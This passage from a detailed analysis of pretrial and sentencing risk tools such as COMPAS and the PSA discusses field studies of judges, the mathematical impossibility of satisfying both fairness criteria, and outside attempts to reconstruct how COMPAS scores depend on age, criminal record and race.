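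The field studies described here examined the PSA and the pretrial and sentencing tools that Kentucky and Virginia adopted, not COMPAS. A COMPAS report gives a judge scores but no recommended sentence, so she is at least as free to ignore it as judges were to ignore those tools.

When Kentucky made a pretrial tool mandatory, judges released more low-risk and medium-risk defendants and fewer high-risk ones, according to Green. Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that the overall rise in releases was small and faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright, who studied the same state a year later, found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for moderate-risk black defendants than for similar white ones. A racial gap in releases can therefore remain even when the tool makes the same recommendation for black and white defendants.

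Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened in Virginia after judges adopted a risk tool. According to Zilka and colleagues' summary, incarceration and crime rates did not change, and there was no evidence that racial disparities in sentencing changed.

The best-designed test, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. Court staff calculated a PSA score for every case, and the case number determined, effectively at random, whether the judge saw the score. Another formula turned the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit.

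*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 70 percent of cases when the judge did not see it and 75.5 percent when the judge did. The recommendations were much harsher than the judge's decisions. Even when the judge saw them, almost half of the recommendations for cash bail (162 of 335) ended in a signature bond, while only 70 of 613 recommendations for a signature bond ended in cash bail. The share of defendants who got cash bail was 25 percent without the score and 26 percent with it.

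Checking whether the score improved decisions is hard because nobody can see how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation solves part of this problem, since the two sets of cases should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Researchers can count the people in each set who got a signature bond and did stay out of trouble. If one set has fewer of them, the judge must have imposed cash bail on more of the people who would have done so.

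Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the PSA's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the PSA automatically would have done worse at anticipating missed court dates and new violent crime than the judge did, whether or not the judge saw the score, mainly because it would have needlessly imposed cash bail on more people. They also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it did worse too.

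These results weaken the claim that tools beat judges, but they do not show that the PSA ranks defendants badly. It recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for the judge. When few defendants go on to cause trouble, a rule that demands bail more often will usually make more mistakes, even if its ranking is good. The problem may be where the county set the threshold for cash bail. The analysis also used interim data from one county, and a signature bond is not quite the same as release.

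*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigned some of the Dane County cases that came with a score to simulated extra judges and measured how far the estimated effect moved from the original. If judges respond differently depending on how a trial distributes scores among them, the result from one courtroom may not hold in another.

The most encouraging report comes from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the PSA in 2014. According to Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release*, a study of more than 60,000 people's cases found less use of money bail and more releases, with no rise in missed court dates or new crime. Arnold Ventures paid for the PSA, but the research organisation MDRC did the study. The county also trained its judges and changed other policies at the same time,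 so the score may explain only part of these results, or none of them.

Most places have seen less change than that. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* attributes this to how courts introduced the tools. Nearly all courts made the recommendations advisory, judges often ignored them, and the use of money bail and pretrial detention hardly fell. Binding recommendations would have more effect, but for defendants with high scores they would come close to the automatic detention that the Partnership on AI's experts almost unanimously opposed.

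## Whether one score can pass both tests of fairness

For general recidivism, COMPAS fails ProPublica's test, equal error rates, and comes close to passing Northpointe's, equal predictive value. Within a year of ProPublica's article, three groups of researchers had shown that no formula can pass both tests if police rearrest Black and white defendants at different rates and the formula sometimes makes wrong predictions.

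### An identity behind the error rates

The shortest proof is in Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), and it needs only the two-by-two table of labels and outcomes. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. Of these, $pN$ have a new arrest and $(1-p)N$ do not. The higher-risk label correctly catches a share $1-\text{FNR}$ of the first lot, where FNR is the false negative rate, and wrongly falls on a share FPR, the false positive rate, of the second:

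$$\text{correct labels} = pN(1-\text{FNR}) \qquad \text{false alarms} = (1-p)N \times \text{FPR}$$

If the positive predictive value (PPV) is 60 percent, there are 40 false alarms for every 60 correct labels, and in general the ratio of false alarms to correct labels is $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Dividing the second expression above by the first gives the same ratio, so the two must be equal. $N$ cancels, and rearranging gives

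$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

This is bookkeeping. It holds for any yes-or-no label, including one that a judge assigns by instinct. ProPublica's tables for Broward fit it exactly, as they must:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, $p$ | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| $p/(1-p)$ | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ | 0.588 | 0.691 |
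| $1-\text{FNR}$ | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product: false positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |

If Northpointe rebuilt COMPAS so that the label had a predictive value of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent for both races, the last two factors would be the same for everyone, 0.667 × 0.65 = 0.433. Multiplying by the first factor, which differs between the races only because their base rates differ, gives a false positive rate of 46 percent for black defendants and 28 percent for white ones.

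In this hypothetical version, black defendants have 1.63 times the false positive rate of white defendants. The real ratio is 1.91 because the real label also applies to a larger share of rearrested black defendants than of rearrested white defendants. With Barenstein's corrected base rates of 43 and 30 percent, the hypothetical ratio rises from 1.63 to about 1.76, so the correction doesn't remove the problem.

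### The same result for scores

A label throws away most of the information in a score, so one might hope that the full score could do better. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it can't. They considered scores that are probabilities. (COMPAS deciles are not, but one could replace each decile with the rearrest rate of the people in it.) They set three conditions:

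- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of 0.3, 30 percent have a new arrest, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who are not rearrested have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are rearrested have the same average score in both groups.

Northpointe's defence relies on a version of the first condition, while ProPublica argues that COMPAS violates the other two. The theorem shows that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

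The idea of the proof is short. If 100 people have a score of 0.3 and the score is calibrated, 30 of them have a new arrest, and their scores also add up to 30. The same is true at every score, so the average score in a group equals its base rate $p$. Call the average score of people who are not rearrested $x$ and the average score of people who are rearrested $y$. Then

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

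The two balance conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. But if $p$ differs, each group has its own straight line relating $x$ to $y$, and the lines cross only at $y=1$, $x=0$. Prediction is perfect there, since everyone who will be rearrested scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Otherwise the groups must differ in $x$, $y$ or both. With the Broward base rates, if rearrested people of both races averaged 0.6, black people who were not rearrested would have to average 0.42 and white people who were not rearrested 0.26.

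If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the conflict goes away. Giving everyone the same score would then satisfy all three conditions, though it wouldn't help a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues add that their result doesn't depend on who or what produces the scores. A court that replaced COMPAS with judges' own estimates of risk would face the same conflict and would have no record of the estimates.

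### One threshold, unequal errors

Which test to give up is not a mathematical question. Some critics of ProPublica think the choice is easy, because false positive rates can differ even when a court applies the same rule to everyone. In an invented example with three groups of 100 people, the court knows each person's risk exactly and detains anyone whose chance of a new arrest is above 50 percent.

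| | Group X | Group Y | Group Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| People with a 40% risk | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| People with a 20% risk | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% | 100% |

Group X has three times the false positive rate of group Y only because more of its members are above the threshold. Groups X and Z have the same base rate, but their error rates are even further apart, so equal base rates make it possible to pass both tests but don't guarantee it. Economists who study discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone above the threshold, however far above, while the fairness of the rule depends on where the threshold is.

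A false positive rate can also improve without anyone being treated better. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a survey, explains that arresting more innocent people and labeling them low risk lowers the rate. If Broward's police had also arrested 1,637 harmless black residents and the software had rated them all low risk, the false positive rate for black defendants would have fallen to the white rate of 23.5 percent. The 805 black defendants who were false positives would have been no better off.

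Northpointe's test can also miss deliberate discrimination that ProPublica's would detect. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an official who wants to release every white defendant, in a population where 20 percent of each race would reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores what he knows about white defendants and gives them all 20 percent. His scores are calibrated, since a score of 20 percent means a 20 percent risk for either race. He then detains everyone above 30 percent, which includes some black defendants and no white ones.

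### What equal error rates would cost in Broward

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated what would be lost by passing ProPublica's test. They assume that detaining a person is worthwhile only if it prevents, on average, more than a fixed number of violent crimes. If that number is 0.2, detention is worthwhile only for people with more than a 20 percent chance of committing a violent crime. Under this assumption, the best rule has one threshold for everyone. A rule that equalises false positive rates nearly always needs a different threshold for each race, such as detaining white defendants who score above 4 but black defendants only above 6.

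They tried this on the 3,377 black and white defendants in ProPublica's file for violent recidivism. They fitted their own risk model, leaving out race, and it predicted slightly better than COMPAS (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73). Each rule detains 30 percent of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high for violence. The table compares three fairness rules with the single threshold:

| Rule | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Rise in violent crime by released defendants |
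|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

For every 1,000 defendants, equalizing false positive rates would therefore mean jailing about 42 people whom the single threshold would release, and releasing the same number of riskier people. The 7 percent increase in violent arrests is small in absolute terms because such arrests are uncommon. At the 11 percent rate in ProPublica's larger violent sample, it comes to at most eight extra violent arrests per 1,000 defendants.

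The single threshold detains 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people with no new violent arrest, it detains 32 percent of black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. A county could reasonably accept eight more arrests to close that gap, or decline to.

The stronger objection to separate thresholds is one of principle. Stephanie Wykstra, in Issues in Science and Technology's *What is “Fair”?*, quotes a Stanford team who wrote that scoring white defendants higher than equally risky black ones would violate "the fundamental tenet of equal treatment". That argument assumes that arrests track offending equally well for both races, which is more doubtful for drug offences than for violence. Where they don't, a single threshold for the risk of arrest holds black and white defendants to different standards for the risk of offending.

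The best rule also changes if detention harms some people more than others. A poor defendant, for example, may be more likely than a richer one to lose his job over a week in jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume the harm is the same for everyone, though they say their formal results don't depend much on this assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Long argues that where mistakes harm one group more, fairness calls for a different threshold for that group.

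### How close a score can come

The theorems rule out passing both tests exactly, but a court might accept a score that nearly passes both. Chouldechova calculated that if the label in Broward kept the same predictive value of 59 percent for both races, and the false positive rate for black defendants fell to the white rate, the false negative rate for black defendants would rise from 28 percent to about 70 percent. The label would then miss most of the black defendants who were rearrested.

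She thinks it may be better to let the predictive values differ. If black defendants had the same two error rates as white defendants, their predictive value would be 70 percent under the identity, against 59 percent for white defendants. A judge who read the label the same way for everyone would then underestimate the risk of black defendants relative to white defendants. The 11-point gap is substantial, but Broward's judges were already working with a larger one between high-risk men and high-risk women.

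Bell and colleagues found in 2023 that allowing small violations often makes it possible to satisfy several fairness tests roughly, especially when the model predicts well. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why accuracy helps. For any score that is accurate for the population as a whole, they show that

$$\text{miscalibration} + \text{error imbalance} = \text{MSE} \times \big[P(\text{black}\mid\text{rearrested}) - P(\text{black}\mid\text{not rearrested})\big]$$

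Miscalibration is the racial difference in rearrest rates among people with the same score. Error imbalance is the racial difference in average score among people with the same outcome. Both are weighted averages. Mean squared error (MSE) measures how far the predicted chances of rearrest are from what happened. A designer can shift unfairness between miscalibration and error imbalance, but can reduce the total only by predicting better.

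In ProPublica's tables, Black defendants made up 66.3 percent of those rearrested and 54.7 percent of the rest, a difference of 0.116. If each label stands for the rearrest rate of the people who have it, the mean squared error is 0.226. Unequal errors and miscalibration then total 0.026, with unequal errors accounting for 56 percent and miscalibration for 44 percent. The miscalibration share is surprisingly large, since COMPAS is supposed to pass that test. Most of it comes from the low-risk label, where the racial gap in rearrest rates is wider. Using ten deciles instead of two labels would split the total differently.

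Better prediction would ease the conflict between the two tests only slowly. Giving every defendant the average rearrest rate produces a mean squared error of 0.249, and the two COMPAS labels reduce that error by only about 9 percent. Elzayn and Goldin also tried standard methods for making models fairer on the Broward data. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and total unfairness grew because the methods also made predictions less accurate. This total is not a moral measure, because unfairness to one race can cancel out unfairness to the other.

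*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) drops the theorems' assumption that base rates are fixed. In its model, people respond to the penalties they expect. A designer first adds randomness to the labels until the error rates match, then sets penalties for each group so that both offend at the same rate. Both tests then hold, but two people with the same label may get different penalties because they belong to different groups. For bail or sentencing, that looks harder to defend than the original disparity, and the method would work only if defendants knew the penalties and acted on them.

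*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) rules out another approach, removing information about race from the data before fitting a formula. If rearrest rates differ by race and the cleaning removes all information about race, both overall and separately among people who are rearrested and people who are not, the data can no longer predict rearrest at all.

### Which mistakes matter

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that the two tests address different questions. She says predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe, while fairness is usually about what the judge should do, which also depends on how bad each mistake would be. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil suit and acquit him in a criminal trial. Her belief is the same in both, but convicting an innocent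 man is a much worse mistake than making him pay damages.

Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. For COMPAS it is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white ones. She concedes that this difference doesn't show that anyone decided false alarms matter less when the defendant is black, though it can look that way. Groups X and Y above have ratios of 1.3 and 0.2 under a single rule that weighs mistakes identically. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason for courts to check the arrest data more carefully and to ask whether past injustice produced the difference in base rates. A parole board that counts childhood abuse against a prisoner may predict correctly and still add to a wrong already done to him. These are good reasons for care, but they would apply just as much if the error rates matched.

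Chouldechova shows more directly who bears the harm. Suppose a higher-risk label adds a year to a sentence. Among people who would not be rearrested, black defendants would then serve on average about two and a half months longer than white defendants, which is the year multiplied by the 0.214 gap in false positive rates. Calibration does not reduce this difference.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only proposed statistical test that fairness requires, because without it the same score is evidence of different risks in different groups. Hu objected in 2025 that a score calibrated for one pair of groups won't be calibrated for every other grouping unless it predicts perfectly. In Broward County, for example, a given general score corresponds to nearly the same risk for black and white defendants but overstates women's risk of reoffending.

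Which errors seem unfair depends largely on how the label is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mayson and Grant for the point that extra false positives seem unfair to black defendants if they lead to jail, but not if they lead to a useful service. COMPAS is used for both kinds of decision. If a probation office gave its best programme to people with the higher-risk label, the people with reason to complain would be the 48 percent of rearrested white defendants whom the software had rated low risk.

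*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rough guide to choosing a fairness measure. Equal false positive rates suit detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. Equal false negative rates may suit a screening test that leads only to a second look, and calibration suits a clinical score that a doctor reads against one threshold. The guide doesn't settle the COMPAS case because two of these measures fit it. A bail judge reads a score against her own threshold, as the doctor does, but the result is detention.

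Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the dilemma comes from judging a decision procedure in isolation from the conditions around it. Chouldechova's sentencing example gives this some support. The harm is the penalty multiplied by the gap in error rates. Base rates limit how far anyone can close that gap, but a legislature can change the penalty. If the label added six months instead of a year, the extra time would fall from two and a half months to a little over one, even if the scores and errors stayed the same.

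## Whether the score depends on race, age or criminal record

The fairness tests compare scores with later arrests, so they can be run without the formula. ProPublica also made a claim about the formula itself, based on a regression in which the odds of a medium or high score were 1.61 times as high for black defendants as for otherwise similar white defendants. Race is not an input, so the difference must come either from answers correlated with race or from a flaw in the regression.

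Northpointe could settle this by publishing its weights. Since it has not, outsiders have tried to work the formula out from the scores. Rudin and colleagues took the raw scores from ProPublica's files, added probation records from the Broward clerk's office and filled in as many items as they could:

| Scale | Score that uses it | Items they could fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | All 4 |
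| History of violence | Violent | 8 of 9 |
| History of noncompliance | Violent | 3 of 5 |
| Vocational/educational | Both | None |
| Substance abuse | General | None |

The two scales they could not fill in cover school, work and drug use, where one would expect stand-ins for race.

### Reading the effect of age off the lowest scores

An ordinary regression of score on age would also pick up the effects of anything that varies with age, such as unemployment if young defendants are more often out of work. Rudin and colleagues avoided this by looking only at the lowest scores at each age. According to Northpointe's guide, only the two age inputs can lower a score, and the scales can only raise it. The lowest possible score at any age therefore belongs to someone whose first arrest is the current one and who has the minimum on every scale. If the data include such a person at most ages, the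 lower edge of a plot of raw scores against age shows the effect of age alone.

At most ages, the researchers found people with no criminal record who had been arrested for the first time. They could not check those people's answers about work and drugs, but at some ages as many as seven people share exactly the same lowest violent score. That would be an odd coincidence if those seven had different problems that the file doesn't record.

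If the printed formula were right, the edge would be a straight line. It bends. Rudin and colleagues set aside fewer than ten people for each score whose ages were probably wrong, and fitted line segments to about a hundred of the people on the edge. For the violent score they got

$$f(\text{age}) = \begin{cases} 1.815 - 0.205 \times \text{age} & \text{up to } 21.8\\ -1.114 - 0.070 \times \text{age} & 21.8 \text{ to } 34.5\\ -2.151 - 0.040 \times \text{age} & 34.5 \text{ to } 47.9\\ -2.865 - 0.026 \times \text{age} & \text{above } 47.9 \end{cases}$$

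Each year of age before 22 lowers the violent score eight times as much as each year after 48. The rate of decline changes less for the general score, which falls by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year up to 50 and by 0.021 a year after that.

Under this formula, an 18-year-old with no record and no problems on any scale has a raw violent score of −1.88. In the composite norm group, that is decile 5, or medium risk. The same person at 25 would have −2.86 and be in decile 2, and at 40 would have −3.75 and be in decile 1. (Broward may have used another norm group, which would move these deciles.)

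The curve also fits an example in Northpointe's guide, in which a 51-year-old man's score rises from 3 to 8 when his age is changed to 25. The guide's conversion table implies a rise of 1.0 to 1.5 raw points, and the curve gives 1.33. The comparison is only approximate because the example also lowers the man's age at first arrest.

A bend could arise from sample size alone, because the data include more young people than old ones and a larger group tends to have a lower minimum score. Rudin and colleagues checked this by sampling at most 150 people of each age, and the lower edge of the scores barely changed.

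Northpointe called the printed formula informal but did not dispute that the score's relationship with age is curved. It replied that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the scope of a guide for practitioners, which reads like an admission that age enters the formula as a curve. The rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, objects that readers who find an equation in an official guide will take it as the calculation.

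The curve may combine the effects of current age and age at first arrest, because the two are the same for people on the edge. Rudin and colleagues looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none.

Stevenson and Slobogin's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (2018) also found that the violent score depends mainly on age. Age alone explained almost 60 percent of the variation in the same Broward data, far more than criminal record, sex or race did. Eighteen-year-olds scored twice as high on average as 40-year-olds, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018). Rudin and colleagues object that Stevenson and Slobogin used only linear models and could not separate age from unrecorded answers, but the two studies agree that age is important.

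Stevenson and Slobogin worry that judges may misread such a score. American courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less to blame for what they do, but youth also makes a new offence more likely. A judge who sees "high risk of violence" may take it as a sign of bad character when it results mostly from the defendant's age. If she doesn't know how much age contributed to the score, she can't correct for it.

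### How much the criminal record adds

Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age curve from everyone's raw score. The remainder should contain the effects of criminal record, school, work and drug use. They plotted this remainder against the items on past violence and again found a fairly clean edge for the violent score, but subtracting that as well made little difference. For the general score, they found no clear edge when they plotted the remainder against the number of prior charges.

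Rudin and colleagues then trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal record. These ranged from linear regression to boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The models predicted the remainder poorly, and the researchers concluded that both scores depend only weakly on criminal record.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own rerun of ProPublica's regression, in which each prior offence multiplies the odds of a medium or high score by 1.17. Five prior offences therefore roughly double the odds.

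Northpointe pointed out a likely cause of the weak result. COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can produce several charges. For their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues treated all charges with the same date as one arrest and plotted the general score again. The lower edge of the plot became clearer, and they accepted that cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal record. Their finding about age has held up much better than the one about criminal record.

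### Adding race to the models

Since the observed items explained so little, the missing scales for school, work and drug use might explain a lot. Rudin and colleagues had no data on these, but reasoned that they go along closely with race. If they had a large effect, a model that knew each person's race should predict the remainder much better. These are the typical errors, in raw-score points, with and without race:

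| Model | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Adding race to the model reduces the error in every row, but never by more than about 3 percent. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal record are known.

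A small gain in prediction can hide an effect that matters to a defendant, though. Suppose black defendants, who make up about half the file, score $d$ points higher than otherwise identical people. Knowing race would then reduce the squared error by about $d^2/4$. With boosted trees, the squared error for the general score falls from 0.271 to 0.256, so

$$\frac{d^2}{4} \approx 0.015, \qquad d \approx 0.25$$

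The same calculation for the violent score gives about 0.18 points. In the middle of that scale, a decile in the composite norm group is 0.2 to 0.3 points wide, so the errors in the table are compatible with a racial difference of most of a decile. This rough estimate assumes that nothing else in the model helps to predict race. If something does, the true difference would be larger. It would be smaller if part of the gain came from defendants who are neither black nor white.

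Rudin and colleagues rightly say that a good model that uses race does not prove that COMPAS depends on race, but by the same reasoning, neither does a nearly equal model without race prove that COMPAS is independent of it. The age analysis got around the missing answers by using the lowest scores, but the race comparison does not get around them.

### What three age bands can do to a regression

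Rudin and colleagues' best argument against ProPublica is that its analysis controlled for age too coarsely. Larson and colleagues sorted defendants into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), and their regression treated everyone in a band, such as a man of 26 and a man of 44, as the same age. According to the reconstructed curve, age alone makes a 25-year-old's general score 0.87 points higher than a 45-year-old's.

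Grouping ages into bands would not affect the race result if black and white defendants in each band had the same ages, but black defendants in Broward tend to be younger. Suppose, with invented ages, that black defendants in the middle band average 31 and white defendants 34. On the curve, that three-year gap corresponds to a difference of about 0.17 points. The regression can't attribute this difference to age, because both groups are in the same band, so it attributes some of it to race. An age difference of this kind would produce a race effect even in a formula that used only age.

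Rudin and colleagues made a weaker version of this criticism in a June 2019 draft, where they said that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published article describes the three age bands correctly.

It is still unknown how much of the 1.61 comes from the age bands. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the regression included only people with two years of records, but the cutoff error that Barenstein found let in people with less. Rudin and colleagues removed them, which left 5,759 people, and ran the regression again with the same three bands. The odds ratio for black defendants rose slightly, from 1.61 to 1.68. (The effect for women shrank enough that it could have been due to chance, which weakens ProPublica's finding that women were more likely than similar men to be rated medium or high risk.) They did not report a regression with age as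 a curve, which would have been the most direct test of their argument. Anyone with ProPublica's files could run one.

### Age and the gap in false alarms

Rudin and colleagues also used age to question ProPublica's error rates. Their one-line rule, which flags everyone aged 24 or younger, produced racial gaps of about 10 percentage points in both error rates, and the pattern held in all ten random parts of the data. Their summary calls this rule as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. That overstates the result, because the gap in false positive rates for COMPAS is about 21 points. But they add that a simple model using age and the number of prior offences is just as unfair as COMPAS. If so, the COMPAS formula could produce the gap ProPublica found without a hidden proxy for race.

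They then argue that ProPublica's error rates prove nothing. They reason that ProPublica controlled for age and criminal record in its regression, so it must have thought a score based on those two things would be fair, yet its error rates control for neither. This goes too far, because the regression compares the scores of otherwise similar people, while the error rates measure how often each group is wrongly labeled. A county could accept that age belongs in the formula and still object that black defendants who stay out of trouble get the higher-risk label about twice as often as white defendants who do.

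Rudin and colleagues suggest comparing error rates within each age group instead, but they concede that any policy aimed at young people falls more heavily on black defendants when those defendants are younger on average.

### Neighbourhood as a stand-in

Where a person lives can also stand in for race, since American cities are heavily segregated. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, added each defendant's home census tract, a small area used for counting the population, to Broward court records from 2013 to 2016. Jabri's models explained 64 to 65 percent of the variation in raw general scores. Neighbourhood accounted for 3.7 to 6.7 percent of the variation but for 19 to 24 percent of the gap between black and white defendants' scores. It also accounted for 9 to 19 percent of the gap between defendants with a public defender, whom Jabri treats as poor, and other defendants.

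Jabri's result shows why a small gain in prediction is weak evidence that race has little effect. A factor that differs a lot between racial groups can explain a fifth of the gap in their scores, even if it adds almost nothing to the accuracy of a model that predicts everyone's scores.

The study can't show that COMPAS uses neighbourhood. The form does ask about crime and gangs where the person lives, but census tract could also reflect differences in schooling, jobs or friends. Outsiders also disagree about what goes into the general score. Jabri lists criminal record, friends' involvement in crime, drug use and juvenile offences, while Rudin and colleagues list the two age inputs and scales for criminal record, school and work, and drug use. Both rely on Northpointe's documents. If friends' involvement in crime does count, the files lack another input through which race could affect the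 score.

### Building an imitation of COMPAS

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained one model to imitate the COMPAS scores and another of the same type to predict rearrest, using the same people and information. Each model adds up a separate curve for each factor, so the two can be compared factor by factor. Where the curves differ, COMPAS may be giving the factor more or less weight than the rearrests justify.

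They first tried this on scores whose workings they already knew. The New York police's stop-and-frisk records include reasons for each stop, and other researchers had built a simple score from three of those reasons, worth 3, 1 and 1 points. Their imitation of it recovered those point values exactly. The imitation of a Chicago police score gave weight to the eight factors the police said they used and almost none to eight others, including race and sex.

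The number of prior offences had a similar effect in the two COMPAS models. This fits better with a score that uses criminal record in the usual way than with the weak effect Rudin and colleagues reported. Among otherwise similar people, the imitation model rated black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than rearrests suggested. It also overstated women's risk, which is consistent with the rearrest rates for each score.

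Tan and colleagues' result on race came from comparing people with the same age, sex, record and charge. Flores and colleagues compared people with the same score, so the two findings do not conflict.

But the model imitated COMPAS poorly, missing the score by about 2 points on the scale from 1 to 10, and more complicated models did no better. When Tan and colleagues added 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes, the error fell only from 2.0 to 1.98. When they trained on only 1,000 people, it rose only to 2.1. The error therefore came more from missing information than from a shortage of people.

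They tested this by checking whether both models made errors on the same people, as they should if COMPAS uses an input that helps to predict arrest but is missing from the file. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13, compared with close to zero in the three other datasets the researchers examined. In such a model, race can pick up the effect of missing inputs. The excess risk for black defendants may therefore come from answers about school, work or drugs. The arrests used as the yardstick may also be biased.

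Tan and colleagues' imitation also gave 18- and 19-year-olds low risk scores, which conflicts with the steep curve that Rudin and colleagues found. Rudin and colleagues' result is more believable here because only 3 percent of Tan and colleagues' sample was between 18 and 20, and Stevenson and Slobogin found the highest scores at 18.

### Every model that fits nearly as well

A single model that imitates COMPAS may rely on race by accident. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici therefore studied a family of flexible models of the violent score and kept every one whose error was within about 10 percent of a good reference model's. Statisticians call this a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event.

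To measure how much a model relies on a factor, they swapped its values between people at random and divided the new error by the old one. A ratio of 1 means the model ignores the factor, and a ratio of 2 means that its error doubles without it. They used 3,373 black and white defendants, 500 to set up the models and the rest to test them:

| Factors scrambled together | Reference model | Range across all good models |
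|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Some good models ignore race and sex completely, and even the one that depends on them most does so less than any good model depends on age, record and charge. But the range for race and sex reaches 1.56, so the error of a model that fits the scores well could rise by 56 percent without them. Fisher and colleagues describe the role of race and sex as somewhere between none and modest, and their method can't determine which. It also assumes that at least one model in the family relies on race, sex and their unrecorded stand-ins as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check.

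*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) reports a similar result for all 7,214 people in ProPublica's general file. Some good models do not use race, and race matters mainly in models that make little use of prior record. These models predict rearrest, not the COMPAS score, so they show that a good risk formula can omit race but do not show what Northpointe's formula contains.

ProPublica's odds ratio of 1.61 is for the general score, which is harder to reconstruct than the violent score. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021), which applies the same idea of studying all good models to the general score, notes that the violent score seems easier to predict. Rudin and colleagues' errors were also larger for the general score, so their evidence on race is weaker for the score behind ProPublica's main charge.

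Fisher and colleagues also doubt that anyone can fully separate race from criminal record. They treat prior offences as a legitimate factor, but acknowledge that where police arrest black people more often for minor offences, a misdemeanour record is partly a measure of race. A regression that holds the record fixed would then miss part of the effect of race, and so would all the reconstructions described here.

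## How many of the 137 answers the scores need

Rudin and colleagues looked for 26 answers per score, not 137, to rebuild the two COMPAS recidivism scores. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* gives 25 items for the general score and 28 for the violent one, while equivant says the risk assessment "has six inputs only". Most of the disagreement arises because these numbers count different things.

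One version of the form, a Wisconsin questionnaire from 2011, has 137 check-box questions in fifteen categories, by Karp's (2023) count in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*. Each answer counts towards a scale, and a risk formula uses a few scales and two ages.

For the violent score, the counts add up to the guide's 28: 9 items in the history of violence scale, 5 in the noncompliance scale, 12 in the vocational and educational scale by Rudin and colleagues' count, and the two ages. (The guide gives the vocational scale only 11 items, so one of its figures is probably off by one.) The three scales and two ages make five inputs. The sixth may be arrest rate, which Karp found listed with the guide's factors on an equivant page from 2020.

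It is less clear which answers the general score uses, because accounts of its inputs conflict and the guide's total of 25 fits both. Rudin and colleagues list criminal involvement, school and work, and substance abuse, which add up to 25 with 11 vocational items and no ages. The guide lists criminal associates and juvenile delinquency instead of school and work. Its items for criminal involvement, associates and substance abuse add up to 21, which leaves four for the ages and the juvenile record.

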